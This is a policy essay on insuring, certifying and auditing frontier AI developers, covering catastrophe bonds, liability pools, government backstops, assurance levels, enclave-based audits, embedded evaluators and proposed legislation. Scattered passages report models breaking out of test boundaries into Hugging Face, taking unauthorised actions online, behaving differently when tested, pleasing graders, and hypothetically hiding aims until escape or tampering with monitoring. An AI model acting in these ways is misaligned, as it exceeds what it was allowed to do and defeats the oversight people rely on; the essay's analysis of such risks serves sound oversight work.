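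Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before any disaster, so payment to victims doesn't depend on the investors staying solvent. But this is an expensive way to buy cover, because every dollar of cover needs a dollar set aside, whereas an insurer can use the same dollar to back many policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

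Deciding when a bond should pay is harder for AI than for earthquakes, where the payment can depend on measured magnitude. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker, but the event might have done no harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a threshold, but that would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The essay suggests a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who was liable.

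To encourage safety, the essay proposes tying each developer's coupon to an independent safety index, so that safer companies would pay less. The sums are small. Five developers paying $10 million a year each would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover, and a safety score good enough to halve a developer's payment would save it only $5 million a year. The essay suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds a condition of a licence, though the bonds would then be part of licensing rather than an alternative to it.

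The essay also argues that the bonds would reveal information, since a bond that nobody wanted to buy would suggest that the danger was greater than people had assumed. This seems optimistic, because a 12% coupon fits an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5 as well as it fits an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2. Investors might also stay away because an AI disaster would also hurt their technology shares, or because they can't judge the models. Trout and colleagues also object that somebody must still do the costly work of assessing the developer before anyone can sell the bond.

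### Sharing the bill among developers

Weil suggests making every frontier developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. If a developer with $200 billion in assets did $600 billion of damage, its four rivals would each owe $100 billion of the remaining $400 billion. This would make far more money available to victims and give every developer a stake in how careful the others are. But a developer that distrusted a rival's safety tests would still need a legal way to see them. A developer could also go bankrupt because of damage done by a company it had no power to stop. Capping each developer's share would prevent that but leave some victims unpaid.

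The nuclear industry already has a capped version of this. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a scheme that now has three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. Reactor operators then pay up to about $13 billion more through retrospective charges, which they owe only if an accident happens. These charges apply to every licensed reactor, not just the one that had the accident. The third layer is the government, which stands behind the other two.

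The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so the $13 billion comes to about $130 million per reactor. After a $5 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and operators would cover the rest, at about $45 million per reactor. Because operators pay this charge only after an accident, they don't have to keep billions of dollars idle in case one happens.

CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI, but warns that the comparison has limits. Reactors sit in known places under a single regulator, and an accident damages one area. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. These differences make it hard to decide what counts as an AI catastrophe, but they matter less for deciding who should pay, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. An industry layer of $20 billion would cost five developers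 $4 billion each. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, though a start-up probably couldn't.

A vague definition of what the scheme covers could delay payment for years. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion, because the policies excluded acts of war and many people blamed a government for the attack. They settled in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants any law to specify in advance the kind of model failure that counts, the size of loss that triggers the scheme and the official who decides.

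### Government backstops

Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have called for the US government to back AI liabilities. The usual model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers had abandoned the terrorism insurance market. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that the Act requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to their business customers. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums. If the damage is large enough, the government pays most of the rest and later recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance.

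If the government pays 80% of claims above a $200 million deductible, an insurer with $1 billion of claims pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all. The government pays the other $640 million.

Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Carpenter and colleagues are more positive, because insurers still have money at stake through the deductible. But the surcharges fall on commercial policyholders in general, including those whose insurers were careful. For AI, the government could instead charge developers for the backstop in advance and require security measures in return. According to Trout and colleagues, Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit.

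The terrorism programme has never had a claim, so nobody knows how well it would pay one. It is still popular in Congress. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), but the two chambers then still disagreed on some thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

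A scheme for AI could combine a $2 billion policy, $20 billion in charges on the industry and a government share that brings the total to $100 billion:

| Damage | Insurer pays | Industry pays | Government pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $78 billion | Nothing |
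| $16 trillion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $78 billion | $15.9 trillion |

This would work well for a $100 billion disaster but would cover less than 1% of a loss as large as the pandemic's. Weil points out that Congress can set the cap at any level. But raising it to trillions of dollars would help less than it seems to, because most of the taxpayers who had to pay would be victims of the same disaster.

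The most useful part of the terrorism programme may be an annual exercise that Carpenter and colleagues want to copy for AI. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier exercise, about an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion, well over twice the programme's cap. Running the whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

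An AI version would force insurers to think about disasters they would rather exclude from coverage. It could help Congress estimate how large a backstop would have to be, but it would be much less useful for estimating how likely the disasters were. It would also collect information only from insurers, while the companies that build dangerous models have most of the knowledge about them.

### Damages for near misses

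A court can't make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes using punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to make companies pay for nearly causing a catastrophe while they are still solvent.

Suppose a model escapes from a test and does $20 million of damage, and the evidence suggests that one such escape in 1,000 would lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $1 billion per escape, so the court adds $1 billion to the compensation, which a large developer can pay. Over 1,000 escapes, developers would pay an extra $1 trillion, equal to the harm from the one catastrophe expected. They would then have the right incentive to prevent escapes, even though no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

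A judge or jury would struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, yet choosing the lower figure would reduce the award from $1 billion to $100 million. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they would be fifty times as large. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would rather limit or forbid punitive damages, to make developers easier to insure.

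Near-miss damages also require somebody to sue, and nobody has a claim when a near miss hurts no outsider. A developer that could owe $1 billion for an accident also has a strong reason to hide it. Near-miss damages would therefore work only if developers had a strict duty to report incidents and the penalty for not reporting them was large compared with the damages.

### Whether the same precautions prevent both kinds of loss

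Weil argues that the precautions that reduce ordinary insured losses are largely the same ones that prevent disasters too large for any policy to cover. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. If he is right, an insurer with only $2 billion at stake could still make a $16 trillion catastrophe less likely.

His example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with their safeguards switched off. Better containment would have prevented the break-in and might also prevent a much worse escape. Such failures are common enough for an insurer to learn from. CSIS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

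The break-in also illustrates how little an insurer might have to pay. The models touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what they did and for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to by September. If better containment costs $50 million a year and prevents $10 million a year in insured losses, the insurer has no financial reason to demand it, even if it would also prevent a catastrophe. Developers responding to insured losses may therefore take the right kind of precaution but too little of it.

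For some hazards, the precautions don't overlap much at all:

- **Help with biological weapons.** An insurer that pays for wrong answers wants a more accurate model. Greater accuracy reduces claims from doctors and engineers but makes the model more useful to somebody who wants to build a weapon. Lawsuits over smaller crimes might encourage developers to refuse dangerous requests in general, but they wouldn't pay for a specialised defence against a rare expert attacker.
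- **Models that hide their aims.** A model that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control would produce no claims before then. Its developer might even get a discount for its excellent record. Containment would still help, but the insurer would have no losses to tell it that more was needed.
- **Published weights.** Once anyone can download a model, the developer can no longer contain it or monitor its users. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer that decides to publish, which is sensible. But this helps only if the insurer acts before publication, and its own loss still stops at the policy limit.
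- **Harm that nobody can trace.** Trout concedes that insurance struggles where victims can't show who hurt them. If an attacker used several models and kept no records, no developer's insurer might ever receive a claim.

For extreme risks, Weil would supplement premiums by making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

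### What compulsory insurance needs from the state

Mandatory insurance would supply several of the six powers that voluntary insurance lacks. It would bind developers that don't consent, and it would help insurers compel information, because a developer could no longer avoid awkward questions by going without cover.

Whether a law requiring insurance could stop an activity before anyone was harmed depends on its wording. A law that required cover only at release would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, and neither would a licence required only for release. The law would also have to forbid training a frontier model or using it internally without cover. An insurer's refusal would then work like the refusal of a licence, provided that somebody enforced the law.

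The state would also have to impose the sanction. Daily fines on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's would be too small to deter a large developer. A court order to stop would be much more effective, but an insurer can't issue one.

Banning captive insurers and creating a single mutual or pool would stop developers from switching to a more lenient insurer at home. It would do little to stop them from going abroad, where a national insurance mandate is as weak as a national licence.

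Weil argues that the government could run such a system without AI expertise, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct. That is plausible for ordinary accidents. For catastrophes, officials would also have to decide which dangers insurers must cover, which developers are at the frontier and when a new model needs a new assessment. They would need experts for those decisions and for the public oversight that Weil wants to keep. He thinks Congress could link verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for federal oversight and audits of the largest developers.

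## What a certificate of a model's capabilities can establish

Officials deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release, and insurers deciding whether to cover it, will usually rely on tests run by others. The testers give them an attestation, which is a statement by an identified party that a specific claim about a model or developer is true, with evidence that others can check. A certificate is a formal kind of attestation.

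### The parts of an attestation

Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars has all the parts that an attestation needs:

1. a claim, that the car's brakes and lights meet the legal minimum;
2. evidence, in the measurements a mechanic took that day;
3. an attester, the garage that issues the certificate;
4. somebody who relies on it, such as a buyer or a police officer;
5. an expiry date, one year later.

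A vehicle inspection certificate is useful partly because people understand that it doesn't guarantee the brakes will still work in eleven months or that the driver is sober.

Some AI attestations are nearly as clear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives the period it assessed, 16 February to 16 March. It also states that the companies removed no information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

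People use the word "certified" loosely for four checks. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many virology questions it answers correctly. An audit of a company's practices examines whether staff ran the tests the company's policy requires, and what managers did about a bad result. Certification gives a pass or fail against a written standard. Cryptographic proof, which comes from special hardware, shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test.

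A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. It might follow its release policy exactly and still release a dangerous model because the policy is poor. A cryptographic proof of a test result can be valid even if the test's questions are poorly chosen.

### Testing for help with a biological weapon

Suppose a certifier states that "this model gives no material help in making a biological weapon". An insurer would love to have that in writing, but the sentence means very little until the certifier fills in five details:

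| Detail | Example | What an omission leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale on 1 December | The certifier may have tested an earlier, weaker version |
| Tools | Web search and biological design software | The model may be more dangerous with tools that the testers didn't give it |
| Effort budget | Ten working days per participant | A more patient attacker may succeed |
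| Safeguards | Filters off, on a version that doesn't refuse requests | Filters may have hidden an ability that an attacker could unlock |
| Threshold | A gain of at most 10 points over a control group | "Material" could mean almost anything |

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, while testing it with them shows what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI (2026) drew this distinction in August for tests of hacking ability, some of which deliberately use lowered safeguards. Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI also disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

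The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, and lists none for the six other developers it examined. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, graded the plans.

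Groups this small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose five of ten people with the model write a workable plan, compared with two of ten without it. If the model made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded anyway, chance would still put at least five of them in the model's group about 17% of the time. A certifier that insisted on strong statistical evidence of harm would therefore pass the model, even though the success rate in the trial was more than twice as high with it. The certificate should state how large an effect the trial could have detected.

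The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. If its members can use capable open-weight models, a new model might add very little and pass, even though both groups are much more dangerous than people with only a library. Every certificate in a series could therefore be accurate while the risk of an epidemic kept rising.

Question sets are cheaper than trials with people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complicated laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that does much better than this has knowledge that could help an attacker. But neither the score nor a written plan, such as Anthropic's participants produced, shows whether a beginner could follow the model's advice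 in a laboratory.

An accurate certificate would therefore be much longer than the original sentence and claim less. It might state that 50 biology graduates given the 1 December version for ten days, with web search and no safeguards, wrote plans that scored on average less than 10 points higher than those of 50 others given the internet and open-weight models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for publishing this sort of information, including what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions.

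Some of the evidence has to stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that details of its safety work could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders then have to trust an evaluator who has seen the details, so they need to know how much the evaluator was able to see.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how confident an auditor can be. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The costs below are the paper's estimates and are very uncertain.

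| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to a model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
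| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test themselves. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff how the company really makes decisions. These checks could expose sloppy work or cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to deceive the auditors might still succeed.

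In the biological weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could say that several weeks of testing had found no material help from the model. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat part of the developer's own trial and check that the tested model is the one on sale. An auditor would have to reach AAL-3 to say with much confidence that the company had no other, more dangerous model in internal use.

Other models matter because a developer always has more than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from an audit of its well-behaved flagship product. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one, so a certificate for OpenAI's public products could have been correct without revealing the danger. Strong security in one area can also mislead auditors, since a company may protect its public service well but store the model's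 weights carelessly.

Access is a bigger obstacle to better audits than money. Even several million dollars a year is a trivial sum for Anthropic or OpenAI, but companies have to show auditors their most valuable secrets, and the highest assurance levels need technology that doesn't exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

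### Running a test inside protected hardware

Even an AAL-1 auditor has trouble keeping its test questions secret. If it sends them to the developer's computers, the developer could read them and train the next model on the answers. The auditor could avoid this by running the model itself, but developers don't want to hand over the weights.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, offer a way around this. They use an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware can sign a record of the software running inside, using a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. The audit works as follows:

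1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a record of the key and the software, and both the developer and the auditor check it.
3. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score. It also calculates a hash of the model and of the test. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the model changes.
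5. The hardware signs a record that ties these hashes to the score, and the record goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the log and attaches a signed proof to each answer.

The last step prevents a developer from getting a safe model certified and then selling a different one.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon, because the enclaves there couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. Every 100,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) cost $5.80, which is 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU without an enclave. Using ordinary processors multiplied the cost by 21.7, and using the enclave multiplied it by another 2.2. The prototype handled about two tokens a second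 instead of about 200. Compressing the model also lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to about 51%, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to measure a model's capabilities.

Newer hardware has removed most of this cost. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in August 2026 in which AVERI put secret questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside a protected GPU. The extra computing cost was under 5%, based on earlier measurements by Nvidia, the chip's maker. Lawyers and code reviewers cost more.

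The August test still depended on trusting Google in two ways. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary, and Google's own services signed and checked the hardware's record. The model also fitted on a single GPU, unlike the largest frontier models. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

With better engineering, enclaves could probably verify that a certifier tested the right model with the specified questions, but not that the questions were good. A signed record might prove that a model scored 15% on a virology test, though a person would still have to decide whether that score means "no material help". An enclave also can't verify what happened in an uplift trial, where the result depends heavily on who the participants were and how hard they tried.

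### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, outside evaluators began working inside two frontier developers. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what is under it, which is valuable because readers at least learn that something important may be missing.

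Anthropic gives METR more freedom than it gives its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so the evaluator best placed to judge whether a model helps with biological weapons currently needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

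OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Its general terms let it redact confidential information and request delays to publication, but the details differ:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview |
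| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by examining the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

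OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

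Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo researcher that managers had ignored a failed test, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so. Researchers at Nightingale still fear that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

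In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That seems to be the most important gap. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's practices and probably goes beyond AAL-2 in places, but it falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't see the architecture. OpenAI's assessors get some AAL-2 access, but to answer much narrower questions.

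### Why a clean result may mislead

Certifiers often report that they found no evidence of a danger. Such a result is some evidence of safety if the test would probably have found the danger, so critics go too far when they reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could help with a biological weapon. If the test detects such models 80% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to about 2%. If it detects them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%, and the certifier has learned almost nothing. Certifiers rarely know their detection rate, but they could estimate it by hiding a known ability in a practice model and counting how often their testers find it.

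A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found signs of this. MINT Research describes a related experiment by Apollo on versions of an OpenAI model saved at different stages of training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later version 87% of the time. A model that has learned to please graders could do very well in a certification test and behave worse outside it.

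Testers can make it harder for a model to hide an ability by retraining a copy to do its best at the dangerous task. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine the training run, including intermediate versions, training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. Nearly everyone tests only the finished model, but Apollo expects bad behaviour to appear partway through training and no longer be visible by release. It argues that these checks could run alongside training without delaying a release.

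They would require developers to reveal much more, however. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded how the models' behaviour had arisen during training. They also had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

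Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate result can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models, filters and tools. They want a certificate to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. METR (2026) did something similar by hand when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. It published an updated review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to its report, and promised another if the final wording differed in a way that mattered. A certificate also needs a fixed expiry date, since a new tool may make an unchanged model more dangerous.

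AIUC-1, the insurance start-up AIUC's standard for AI agents, uses repeated tests to limit how out of date a certificate can get. After an audit of its safeguards, a company gets a certificate that lasts a year, but it must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it. At the pace of progress Trout and colleagues estimate, the length of task that agents can complete grows by about 70% between quarterly tests, compared with eightfold between annual ones. Quarterly testing is a clear improvement, but it is better at catching common failures in products such as customer service agents than at detecting a rare ability to help an expert build a weapon.

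### What a voluntary certificate can compel

Like voluntary insurance, a voluntary certificate can't bind a developer that declines it. A certifier can also obtain only the information that the developer agrees to provide. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Outside researchers got six days to investigate the break-in. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents about the other 79 incidents, which an assessor could get only with OpenAI's consent.

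A certifier can refuse to certify a dangerous model before anyone is harmed, but the developer can release it anyway. An evaluator embedded at the developer might spot the danger months earlier, during training, but could still do no more than publish a warning. A refusal hurts the developer only if customers, insurers or investors require a certificate.

Developers can avoid scrutiny even more easily with certification than with insurance. A developer that fears a bad result can limit what is tested instead of looking for a more lenient certifier. It could submit only one of its models, for example, or leave the safeguards on during the test. The certificate would be accurate, but only a careful reader would notice what it left out.

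Certification is most promising across borders. An evaluator can run the same test in Shanghai and San Francisco, and Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would have to trust the hardware that runs the audit, though, and the Chinese government might not accept a signature from an American chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that everyone can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the model.

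## Who chooses and pays the certifier

A certifier with good tests and full access may still pass a dangerous model if the developer chose the certifier, pays it and can replace it next year. Supporters of private certification know this, and their designs differ mainly in how much control they give the developer over the certifier's selection, payment and replacement.

### Three designs

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy the services of a private regulator. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They propose this because, in their view, legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical rules quickly enough, and if industry writes the rules instead, nobody accountable to voters decides how much risk is acceptable.

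In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI may approve fraudulent transactions. Licensed private regulators compete to achieve it by whatever method works best. One might write rules and punish violations, while another might build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically. The bank chooses and pays its regulator, and the government audits the regulator's results. The bank must have a private regulator, so it has to pass that regulator's checks to keep operating.

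This works for fraud, which is common enough to count, but not for catastrophes, which are too rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. An official who initially thought a regulator equally likely to be strict or lenient, and then sees its clean record, can be only 52% confident that it is strict. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes technical knowledge that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

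Dean Ball's version makes participation voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asks why regulation should be a government monopoly when Americans distrust monopolies nearly everywhere else. A single AI agency would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and doctors. It might also be underfunded, like the bureau that enforces American chip export controls, which has old computers and too little money even though both parties support its work.

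As in his newsletter, a licensed private body both writes the standard and tests against it, and a developer that passes gains protection from lawsuits. The paper narrows this protection to harm caused by customers who misuse a model, so a developer whose model escaped during an internal test could still be sued.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation and calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government sets safety goals, and IVOs work out how to measure whether a company meets them. Companies could volunteer for certification to earn a "gold standard" seal and perhaps some protection from lawsuits.

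Fathom previously favoured voluntary participation, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and remain voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. This change is sensible because the developer with the most dangerous model would have the strongest reason not to volunteer. However, it requires the state to force developers to take part, whereas Ball hoped the state would do little more than issue licences.

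### What legislators did with them

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed, and Virginia was more cautious, directing a state commission in April 2026 to study independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Connecticut has gone furthest. Its SB 5 creates a multi-year pilot that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. The state sets the outcomes, and certification is voluntary. Weil says a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked him to veto it.

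The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require each of the largest developers to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, so it could have examined the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in.

The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO's report must describe any serious limit on what it could see. The rest of the process runs to a timetable:

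1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer therefore can't ask for a softer version before the government sees it.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary.
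4. If the IVO later decides that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a new report.
5. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

These powers are much stronger than those of METR or Apollo, whose access depends on a developer's consent. However, the bill doesn't directly require the developer to fix problems the IVO finds. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

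The goal is also vague. The IVO must judge whether, given a developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a larger chance of an epidemic than one that didn't. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this kind of choice, but under the bill each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary approves them.

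Commerce could license an IVO only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan. It would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

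| Design | Who sets the goal | Who tests | Who pays | What a pass earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government | A licensed private regulator | The company | The right to operate |
| Ball's private governance | A licensed private body | The same body | The developer | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| Fathom's first version | Government | A licensed IVO | The company | A seal and perhaps protection from lawsuits |
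| Connecticut's pilot | The state | One of up to five approved IVOs | The company | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, in broad terms | A licensed IVO | Probably the developer | No adverse report to Commerce |

The bill's IVO provisions do not specify who pays, and the bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to Commerce's regulations. Since the developer must "retain" an IVO, it would presumably choose and pay one unless those regulations required otherwise. A separate section, on yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, forbids payment that depends on the result.

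The FRONTIER Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November his co-author Lori Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. The bill lapses if Congress hasn't passed it by early January, when Democrats take over the committee.

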